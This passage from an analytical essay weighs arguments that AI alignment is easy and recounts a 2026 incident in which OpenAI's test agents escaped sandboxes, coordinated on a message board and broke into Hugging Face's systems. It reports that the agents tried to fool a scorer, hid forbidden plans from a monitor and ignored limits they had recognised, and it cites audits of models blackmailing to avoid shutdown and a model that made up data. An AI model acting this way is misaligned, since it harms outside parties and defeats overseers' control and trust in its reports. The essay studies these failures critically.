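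This is nearly the same impossibility claim that Samuel made in 1960, and it has the same weakness. ChaosGPT was not alive, and Andreessen was surely right if he meant that it felt no desire to destroy humanity. But a system can pursue goals without feelings, and ChaosGPT had a list of five and took steps toward them, however ineptly, including searching for weapons.

He took the risk from malicious people more seriously. He agreed that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use AI, but answered that most of what they might do is already illegal and that others should use AI to defend against them. He thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI, and he wanted American and Western companies to develop the technology as fast as they could.

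That recommendation is awkward for LeCun's claim that nobody would build a dangerous system, because it gives developers a powerful reason not to stop. LeCun's claim also depends on people looking for danger and recognizing it when they find it. Andreessen thought a machine could not turn on people by itself, and anyone he persuaded would see little point in looking for that danger. If his view were widely believed, someone would be more likely to build a dangerous system.

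### Mitchell and Andreessen since 2025

Mitchell has continued to point out the gap between what AI systems seem to do and what they understand. In a 2025 public discussion at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she gave the example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It drew a room with an elephant and said there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see the picture.

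In July 2025 she wrote in the journal *Science* about a colleague who had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to collect some data from a website. Claude wrote a program and delivered neatly formatted results, but it had made up the data. Mitchell could say that a system with real common sense would not do this, so today's systems are still far from the intelligence she was talking about. But the example shows that a system can be capable enough for people to give it real work and still lack the common sense that was supposed to keep it from doing something absurd.

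Andreessen's most consequential interventions have been political. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. This spending does not show whether he still thinks of AI as a kind of toaster. But he opposes some rules that would penalize developers for releasing dangerous systems, and without such penalties LeCun's argument depends more on developers' restraint.

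## The argument that alignment is easy or already under way

At the Munk Debate, LeCun promised that engineers would make AI safe once somebody had invented the right design. About five months later, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI is easy to control" that there was no need to wait, because developers already have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over another person. Their essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), a reply that quotes it at length.

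Belrose and Pope thought that training makes harmful goals very unlikely in machines, though they did not claim such goals are impossible. Their dispute with the pessimists is therefore almost entirely about how hard alignment is.

### Three reasons to expect control

Belrose and Pope started from access. A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, and its developers can read and change every one. They do so with gradient descent. For each weight *w*, a program works out how a small change would affect the loss *L*, the measure of how badly the network is doing, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

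$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Parents have no equivalent method. They can reward or punish a child and set a good example, but he may still do the opposite. Developers can also repeat an experiment after wiping the model's memory of it, which psychologists cannot do with people.

Their second reason was that training shapes motives directly. They wrote that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would detect it, because the circuitry behind the plot "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance."

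*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objected that having a network's weights does not mean understanding them. Byrnes said that if a language model reliably answered "apple" and not "banana" to some prompt, he might need decades to find a satisfying explanation, whereas aircraft designers could soon explain why their plane pitches left in thin air. Pope replied that the critics had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with reading a network's thoughts, since gradient descent changes the weights whether or not anyone understands them.

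Belrose and Pope's answer works only if the plot affects the training loss. Suppose a weight affects the model's behavior only when the model is running on a computer its developers don't control. If this never happens in training, changing the weight doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't adjust the weight. A plot could still raise the loss indirectly, for instance by tying up circuitry that could be doing useful work. A model that spent half its time scheming would certainly have a higher loss for this reason, but a disposition that lies dormant until a rare opportunity would raise the loss very little.

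Their third reason was that models learn human values early. Human writing is full of moral judgments, so a model trained on it learns a good deal about right and wrong. Pope later argued that because values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, a model should become aligned before it becomes capable enough to destroy civilization on its own. A critic answered that the evidence showed models *evaluating* actions morally, which is different from caring about them. Pinker's argument about brilliant machines had the same gap. Belrose and Pope are better able to address it than he was, because developers can train a model to act on the values it has learned as well as to describe them.

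They also counted jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, as a way to control AI. This stretches the meaning of "control". A model that obeys whoever prompted it last is under someone's control, but that doesn't make it safe if that person is planning an attack.

The first of Byrnes's two larger objections was that the essay takes its evidence from language models, while he expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain and to keep changing its own weights as it thinks. Every experiment on such a system would alter it, so developers could not just reset it and try again. Humans can also keep a desire secret for years without their brains erasing it. If he is right about the design, or LeCun is right about his rival one, some of the essay's best evidence no longer applies. Belrose flatly denied that the essay's case depended on language models and said it held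 wherever developers could optimize a system's weights directly. Byrnes admitted that much of the optimism about language models seemed plausible to him, but so did the pessimistic accounts.

His second objection is that even if control were technically easy, somebody might still build a strongly goal-driven AI to make money, win a war, or just see what happens.

### Counting bad goals

Belrose and Pope next attacked the counting argument that had led many people to expect misalignment. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of such arguments. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had applied this reasoning to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely pursue its own. On this argument, there are "more" possible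 schemers because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, while an honest model needs fairly specific goals.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody that reaches a false conclusion by the same steps: networks that memorize their training examples and fail on everything else far outnumber networks that learn the underlying pattern, so training should nearly always produce memorizers.

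Their example was a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting the 992 right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

which has about 430 million digits. Only one of these ways is correct addition. If training picked among them at random, the network would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. Real networks do learn to add.

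Bad networks are also within reach of training. Belrose and Pope described work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but less than 53% of new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training from the same neighborhood found a network that got 98.5%.

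So counting alone settles nothing, because some networks are far likelier than others. The odds of getting a schemer and not an honest model can be written as

$$\frac{N_S\,p_S}{N_H\,p_H}$$

where *N* is the number of possible goals of each kind and *p* is the average probability that training lands on any one of them. Suppose there are a million scheming goals for every honest one. If training is a billion times less likely to land on each of them, the chance of a schemer is about 0.1%, which happens to be the ceiling that Belrose and Pope suggested. If training is only a million times less likely to do so, the chance is 50%. Counting gives us the first million at best, and nobody has measured the other number.

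The parody also differs importantly from the original, because a network that has memorized its examples fails when tested on new ones, while a competent schemer would pass. Those tests are how we know that memorizers are rare. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes argued that every goal is compatible with success in training, because the best way to serve any goal is to scheme and give the right answers. He agreed that counting would then be negligible evidence about systems that cannot scheme. But he thought that once we assume an AI capable of long-term deception, it no longer matters that most networks are bad at it.

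Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network has a goal stored in one place, like a destination in a satnav. They imagined a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it would exploit some quirk in the estimate rather than blackmail the hospital's managers. It might, perhaps, tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. This is a good reason to expect fewer master plans than the pessimists do. But a system can fail without a master plan, as Wiener's bottle factory did, and in this example the patient still doesn't get his operation.

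### The coin at the end of the level

All these arguments leave open whether good behavior in training carries over to situations that training did not include. A commenter on the counting essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far right of the level, and when they moved it, the AI ran to the right anyway. Its training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, and it had learned the wrong one. But placing the coin elsewhere in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem.

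The result from the altered games is encouraging for Belrose and Pope. The AI could have learned any of countless strange rules that happened to fit those games, but it learned to go for the coin. The fix was also easy, though somebody first had to notice that the coin had always been at the right-hand wall.

When an advanced AI is being trained, its good behavior also coincides with its developers' ability to correct bad behavior. Developers can separate a coin from its usual location by moving it in 2% of training games, but they can't separate good behavior from oversight by giving a model a real chance to seize power in 2% of training runs. They can only stage such chances, and a capable model may recognize that they are staged.

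### Leike's evidence and Hubinger's doubts

By the end of 2025, companies had a good deal of experience with this problem. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reviewed that experience in *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable. Leike is not a skeptic of AI risk, so his optimism is not an example of a skeptic changing their mind. He had been nervous earlier in 2025 because companies had started doing much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied, or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

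Leike's main measure of alignment is automated auditing. One AI puts the model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A second AI judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better than the company's May models, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved. Much of the improvement came from simple fixes. After Anthropic added some targeted examples, prompts and reward data, blackmail-type misbehavior fell to essentially zero in its audits.

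Part of this improvement could have come from models learning to recognize an audit. Leike reported that Anthropic had looked inside its models to estimate this effect and thought it was fairly small. For Opus 4.5, his team found and removed training data that was making the model suspicious of tests, and the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. Belrose and Pope had predicted this kind of inspection and repair. In a footnote, Leike added that it would also be easy to make an evil Claude that was just as capable.

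He called all of this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models do. He wrote that the problem is unsolved for systems that nobody can follow. His plan avoids tackling that problem directly. Humans would align an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, check its work while they still can, and let it work out how to align its successors.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published by late November 2025. He too thinks current models are pretty well aligned, and he expects Anthropic would succeed if it only had to train away bad behavior that people can easily detect. But he wrote that the reasons to expect alignment to be hard had mostly not come up yet.

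In early 2024, Hubinger had described three ways in which a model could become misaligned by learning the wrong thing, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

| Route to misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | His view about two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model picked up from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to spot |
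| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world produces an agent that seeks power and hides its aims | 20–25% | The most worrying, and hardly tested yet |

If the three were independent, the 2024 figures would give a 32% to 43% chance that at least one would prove catastrophic. Lowering only the first, as Hubinger did, reduces this to 29% to 39%. He did not do this calculation himself, and he gave no new figures for the other two. But most of his worry was about those two, which shows how someone can accept all the good news about language models and remain nearly as worried as before.

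The third route is the one instrumental convergence predicts. A company that trains an AI to run a business for years will reward it for acquiring resources and staying in operation. Hubinger expects companies to train such AIs because doing so would be very profitable. Once an agent has long-term goals of its own, it has a reason to fake good behavior to keep them, and then training no longer corrects those goals.

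Hubinger and Leike disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Hubinger called getting AI to do alignment research a "very good plan", but he doubts that people can leave the hard part to it. They would first have to align the AI doing the research, which might require solving some of the hard problems, and a race between companies might leave too little time at the end.

A model can also become better aligned and more dangerous at the same time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, accepts that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. If serious failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage still rises tenfold. The risk also depends on how much effort people put into safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports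 that Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Even that figure, which assumes the world makes the effort, is seven times Belrose and Pope's figure for extinction.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested Leike's plan directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked whether AI agents could find ways to train misbehavior out of other models. Much of the work took place at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time, including deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and obeying harmful requests that came with a jailbreak.

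Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single processor, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

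For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 40% on all three would score 40%.

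The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. For each failure, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in nearly all of the open-ended audits.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test it and revise it based on the results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. The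 agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the humans.

A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

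This is impressive evidence for the engineering claim when developers know what the failure is and can measure it. The agents could improve their methods because a program scored them. No such program exists for failures that nobody has thought of or that a model conceals well. Hubinger had already said that he expected companies to cope with detectable failures, so the study supports the optimistic part of his view but doesn't test the rest. The main target models were also small, with roughly two to seven billion weights, and probably far too weak to plan a deception over months. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, where Hubinger expects the worst trouble.

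A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The figure leaves out any cheating the monitor missed, and according to the paper, these agents were not trying very hard to hide.

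Cheating may not be the main danger. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could go wrong even if the AI is honest and appears to find a solution. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to check, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a new model is safe. AI researchers could make systematic errors in these judgments that neither they nor the humans notice, leaving everyone confident without good reason.

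A commenter on Leike's essay points out that having more AI researchers may not help, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies that miss the same flaws.

### Safety outside the model

Some people are optimistic without having much faith in alignment. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because businesses, laws and habits change slowly even if models improve quickly. In their view, many of the best defenses lie outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether its user is selling something or committing fraud, but the recipient's email provider can filter out fraudulent messages.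 They also argue that people will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable at less important ones.

Their title is easy to misread. Dean Ball (2026), who writes about AI policy, points out in *2023*, an essay subtitled "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer", that they did not mean AI would be boring or predictable. General-purpose technologies have always transformed society in wild ways, but people had time to influence the result. Ball shares their main objection to the pessimists. He does not believe that a single AI system could, just by existing, change the world too quickly for anyone to do anything about it. He also complains that people in AI safety explain too little about what a superintelligence could do, and settle the matter by repeating that it is superintelligent.

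Belrose and Pope's argument depends on training going well, while Narayanan and Kapoor's could hold even if many models were misaligned, as long as institutions limited the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the hospital or bank that buys an AI system. It is less convincing for the companies that build these systems, which can use a new model on the day it is ready. Chen and colleagues already had one Claude model preparing the training data for another, which required no customer to adopt anything. If a dangerous system emerged inside such a company, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to contain it.

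Hanania, who had discussed intelligence with Pinker in 2023, argued more directly in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident had alarmed many people. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) describes alignment as a process with no endpoint. He compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes. Such tests would destroy many dummies, but they would not show that the cars people drive are unsafe.

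His comparison is useful when a company has switched off a model's safeguards to see what the model can do. Even then, we can still learn from the test how much the model's safety depends on those safeguards, which matters if users can remove them.

Hanania also argues that groundbreaking technologies nearly always bring risks, and that the risks usually show up quickly. Cars and airplanes killed people almost as soon as anyone used them. But asbestos, leaded gasoline and the gases that damaged the ozone layer were in wide use for decades before most people understood the harm. The danger from a scheming AI could be even harder to recognize because, unlike those substances, it would be trying to look safe.

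### What AI researchers believe

The people making these arguments are a small and unusually well-read group. Severin Field surveyed a broader group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly a tenth were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with common claims about AI.

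Only 21% of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly states that only 21% had *heard* of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. But more respondents accepted the idea than knew the term, with 51% agreeing that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

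The older skeptical claims were still common. Of those who answered, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 42% that human-level AI (defined in the survey as AI better at science than the best scientists) is too far away to worry about. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. By early 2025, a large minority of ordinary researchers had not made whatever shift toward the engineering claim had taken place among prominent critics.

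Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it, but his data support this only weakly. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The response rate was 10%, so the people who replied may differ a good deal from those who did not.

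Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, including a piece by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI and a news article that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, Russell's piece should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and 24 of the 111 participants dropped out before the final part of the survey.

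## How skeptics explained the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one. Until then, people had argued about the engineering claim mostly from forecasts, small experiments and comparisons with cars and aircraft. Now they had a real failure at one of the world's richest AI companies, with a written record of the agents' reasoning. LeCun saw it as bad engineering that better engineers would have prevented, while one investigator called it a major warning shot.

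### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves the attack worked. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents.

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and found that the instructions were clear. An agent was to use only the specified weakness, and it would fail if it got the flag any other way.

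Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not yield the flag. ExploitGym's makers put the share at 30% to 40%. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI said no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found one another even though they were supposed to work alone, escaped their sandboxes, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

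About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They used AI tools to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, allowing several motives for each. The tools labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in shared computers or passwords. When limited to one main motive per agent, the tools chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI described the motive slightly differently,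 as cheating by finding the solutions, but most agents seem to have been trying both to find solutions and to learn about the scorer.

The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out their flags by a method the rules forbade. They did not submit those flags because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with those flags.

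These findings call for some caution. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, so it may have made the agents look better than they were.

### LeCun's explanation

LeCun gave his view of the incidents to *Fortune* on 1 October, in the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), he said that OpenAI's agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. He said they should have been in sandboxes, but the sandboxes leaked and were horribly designed. He considered such incidents totally preventable and added that several AI labs do not understand cybersecurity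 well enough.

He was ruder about people who draw the opposite conclusion. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he called the effective altruism movement "super toxic". Many of its members worry about extinction from AI. The title refers to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

LeCun is mostly right about the sandboxes. Some of the leaks were previously unknown flaws in commercial software, which OpenAI could not have listed in advance. But engineers know that such flaws exist, and anyone trying to contain a skilled hacker should expect a few to be found. OpenAI concluded that it needed several independent barriers, so that one failure would not let an agent out. It also removed the shared software service that the agents had misused. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, likewise argues that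 a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, though he has a commercial interest in the subject.

His claim that the agents did what people asked is much weaker. The instructions ruled out every route except one, and the agents knew it. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. Wijk and colleagues found many similar remarks in the transcripts they sampled, and no case of an agent deciding that the break-in was part of its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

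LeCun may have meant, more loosely, that OpenAI had trained its agents to get high scores and they went after high scores. This is probably close to the truth, but it describes misalignment, as does Wiener's example of the bottle factory that did exactly what its owner had asked.

The agents read a clear limit in their prompt, repeated it to themselves and then ignored it. This is good evidence for LeCun's complaint that prompts specify objectives too weakly, and he could have cited it in support of his own design. Instead, he tried to make the incident sound more ordinary by saying that the agents had obeyed.

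### Did the harm require a will?

Brooks argued in 2014 that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm. Nobody has found such an intention in this incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in July that its models had acted without malice, "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent he had studied wasn't trying to break things. Yet the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four of its private code repositories. So a machine can do real damage without ill will, at least on this scale.

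An invented example shows how a score can produce the same behavior. Suppose an agent scores 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing. On an ordinary task, honest work has a 60% chance of success, so the agent has no reason to try a wild scheme with a 5% chance. On an impossible task, honest work has no chance, so the same scheme becomes the agent's best option. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Unsolved tasks were only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

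The threat of disqualification worked much like the penalty LeCun proposed in 2019 for the coffee robot. It made cheating less attractive only if the scorer would notice. Many agents responded by studying how to deceive the scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work.

The agents did more than maximize their own scores, though. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered, under pressure from other agents, for experiments that were likely to end their run. One that had plenty of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it had little reason to keep running.

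This is mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents' interest in passwords and shared computers fits the theory, and their sacrifices fit it in one respect, since the theory treats survival only as a means. But wanting a high score for oneself does not explain concern for other agents' scores. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which models used an official tool to work together, and that it spread to situations where they had not been given the tool. If so, the agents had learned a loose set of habits, such as persisting, helping other agents and getting the answer somehow, and nobody had chosen that combination as a goal.

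The transcripts also bear on Belrose and Pope's argument that models learn human values early. These agents had learned something about right and wrong. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another wanted to email a researcher from an account it had no right to use, asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access). But Wijk and colleagues found that such moral concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none that tried to.

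So recognizing that an action was wrong was not enough to stop the agents from taking it. Critics had pointed out this gap in the argument from learned values, but until July they had mostly had to argue for it in the abstract. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read show that many of the agents thought of their work as cheating, although *Fortune* had suggested that they may not have.

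None of this amounts to the scheming that most worries Hubinger. The agents' deceptions mostly targeted automatic graders and security checks. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans, though they warned they could have missed stronger signs. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, at least one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

### Did OpenAI add the safeguards?

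OpenAI had more warning than LeCun's brief description suggests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The main ones in OpenAI's own account are these:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
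| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted access |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found the intruders | It cut off their access |
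| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems | The next day it contacted Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was competent in a narrow sense. Its staff found the flaw that the agents had used, blocked it and told the software's maker. On 8 July, agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI had repaired the software without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for such flaws. The managers leading the response had also not understood how much the messages between agents mattered. In 2019 LeCun said that engineers could add new terms to an objective whenever unforeseen bad behavior appeared. In this case the bad behavior had appeared by May, and the July fix blocked only one way of carrying it out.

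Training had also encouraged the behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original anyway, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time from there and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the research model's training runs. The scoring programs checked the agents' results and not how they got them, so breaking in was rewarded even though nobody had decided to reward it.

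OpenAI already had a tool that might have helped. The tool used other AI models to read the reasoning of agents that wrote code for OpenAI's staff and look for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI had mostly not extended this monitoring to research tests, where it was most needed. In LeCun's old comparison with cars, the monitoring would be the brakes.

LeCun can reply that this was incompetent, and parts of it were. But his claim that nobody would build a dangerous system holds only if such incompetence is rare among the companies capable of building one, and he says that several AI labs do not understand cybersecurity well enough. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that agents from companies other than OpenAI improvised similar message boards. Pinker had already conceded in his September letter that AI companies were more reckless than he had expected.

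*Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an Argentine column in Perfil, points out that LeCun agreed with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, about who was to blame. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the hack. But the column says Bessent thinks the companies must answer for what happened, whereas LeCun thinks there is nothing to be afraid of. LeCun also told *Fortune* that he worries more about regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals, than about extinction.

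Regulatory capture is a real danger, and a rule that only OpenAI could afford to follow would be bad. But if companies with strong reasons to protect their reputations still fail to secure their sandboxes, someone has to make them do better. LeCun's explanation of the incident therefore supports some kind of outside check, even if he dislikes the ones proposed so far.

OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence for LeCun's view. In September, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. LeCun had said developers would give up income if they found a danger before release, and OpenAI did. But his claim was that people would not *build* a dangerous system, and OpenAI had built this one. Holding back a release protects customers, but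 the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers and did its damage during a test inside the company.

For the same reason, Hanania's comparison with crash tests fits this incident poorly. A crash test takes place behind a wall, so people nearby do not have to trust the driver.

### Would known safeguards have been enough?

OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the safeguards worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded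 the question, but they said that the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

A hundredfold reduction is hard to interpret because the agents influenced one another. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. With a hundredth as many cheaters at the start, there might have been no message board to join and so no attack. But a single agent made the discovery that first let the group into Hugging Face's systems, and the others copied it, so seven agents could have been enough for a smaller break-in.

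A more basic problem with relying on these product safeguards is that developers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym without the safeguards. Developers need these measurements, so they will keep running some of their most capable models with the filters off. In such tests, they have to depend on isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI also says that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behavior. A monitor improved after studying an incident should do well on that incident, but this doesn't show how well it would do on the next one, which may look different.

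The alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. OpenAI's tools gave a correct warning on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on duty let the run continue. The company now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring staff to show that an alert is false is an improvement, though such a rule tends to weaken if false alarms are frequent and each one delays expensive work.

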